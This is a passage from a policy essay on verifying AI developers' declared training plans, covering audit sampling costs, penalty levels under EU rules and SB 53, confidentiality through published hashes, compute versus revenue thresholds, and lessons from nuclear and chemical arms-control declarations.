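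Requiring two copies in separate places would largely solve this. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both copies of a record is one in a million, and the chance that any of the 459 records is missing falls to about 1 in 2,000. A regulator could then treat a missing record as seriously as a failed proof, and check further before imposing any penalty.

### Penalties

The amount of auditing needed would vary widely depending on which existing maximum fine a legislature applied to a broken attestation. Suppose that cheating is worth $1 billion to a company with a turnover of $50 billion. Under the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover, the company would risk a fine of $1.5 billion, so the auditor would need a 40% chance of detection for cheating not to pay on average. If 1% of the steps deviate, that takes 51 full-step checks, at a cost of about $700,000.

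SB 53 allows a fine of at most $1 million per violation. If there is only one violation, the auditor would need a 99.9% chance of detecting it, which takes 688 checks and costs $9.6 million. A legislature that wants small fines must therefore pay for a large audit or add another sanction. The EU can already keep a model off the market, which may deter a company more than either fine, though it matters less if the company wants the model for internal use.

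### Keeping the declaration confidential

Peigné and colleagues make the limits public, but competitors can tell from even a compute ceiling how large a company's next model will be. Their commitment also lets the trainer reveal the claims later or on request. A rule could therefore require the company to give the regulator the limits at once but publish only their hash until release. The public would have to trust the regulator in the meantime, but could check afterwards that nobody had changed the limits.

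The specification and the data need stronger protection. Under Cankaya's plan, the auditor holds only signed hashes, and the records stay with the trainer until it submits a sample for checking. A legal power to demand documents would undermine this arrangement, because trade secrets could end up in the regulator's files. An attestation law should specify when a proof is enough and when an investigator may ask for the original material.

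### Smaller companies

American legislators have tried to protect smaller companies with revenue limits. A federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would cover only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft sets the threshold for large developers at $500 million. The state laws use revenue only to decide which developers count as large.

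Revenue is a poor guide to the size of a training run. At $2 per chip-hour and half of peak speed, 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s costs about $112 million. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and $1 billion from investors could pay for that, but the federal draft would not cover it. A compute threshold would cover the start-up and still exempt nearly all small companies.

For runs just above the EU threshold, the type of audit affects a company's costs more than the exact threshold does. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $11 million at the same prices, and a compute-only audit at $15,000–25,000 would add roughly 0.2%. Even if full-step checks cost a third of the usual $14,000 because the model is smaller, 500 of them would cost $2.3 million, or a fifth of the training budget. A regulator could reserve full-step audits for larger runs or pay for them itself. It could also fund a shared tool for writing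 specifications, since every company, whatever its size, would otherwise have to build its own.

### Nuclear and chemical declarations

Arms control treaties already use advance declarations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states must declare certain chemical production at least 60 days before the start of the year in which they expect it. They can add an activity later by declaring it at least five days before it starts, much like a dated amendment.

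A rule that lets developers file late would give them time to finish much of a training run before regulators knew of it. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency's current rule calls for design information as soon as a state decides to build a nuclear facility, but an older version let states wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran went back to the older version in 2007, over the agency's objections, and in 2009 it disclosed an enrichment plant it had been building near Qom.

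Peigné and colleagues point out that both treaties combine declarations with inspections, while the Biological Weapons Convention has had no verification system since it took effect in 1975. They also note that no state has ever used the chemical treaty's power to demand a challenge inspection, so a power that is strong on paper may go unused. The comparison with AI is limited because nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work, but a hidden training run need not leave such traces on the chips.

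### The case against binding plans

Critics can argue that the law should regulate what a model does and leave the training to the developer. Exceeding a ceiling harms nobody if the model is safe, and a run that meets every commitment can still produce a dangerous model. On this view, regulators should test models before release, as the MONITOR Act would have them do. Lighter rules also have more political support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, and binding limits on training go well beyond that.

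Testing before release matters more for most harms to users, but it does little about theft or internal use during training. A regulator also can't wait until after the run to ask for reliable evidence of how the developer trained the model. Thudi and colleagues' work on forged records shows why the developer has to commit early, even if nobody looks at the commitment until something goes wrong.

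Another objection is that binding plans would slow research, because a team that finds a better method halfway through a run would have to ask permission to use it. This is a good argument against binding every setting, but a much weaker one against a compute ceiling with a reasonable margin, since a better method usually reaches the same result with less compute.

A harder objection to answer is that a ceiling would push developers towards methods it doesn't count, such as distillation or longer reasoning after training. Broader counting rules and tests of the finished model would help, but legislators would have to keep revising them, and the EU has been slow to review its own threshold.

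Companies can already file a commitment before training, although nobody has yet built the full proof system. Critics can also say that this gap makes a rule premature, and it is a reason not to punish failed proofs yet. A regulator could ask every company planning a run above, say, 10²⁴ FLOP to register a hash of its specification, data and compute estimate before the run starts, and to reveal the estimate when training ends. This would cost almost nothing and show how far real runs depart from their plans. A legislature needs that information before it sets margins.
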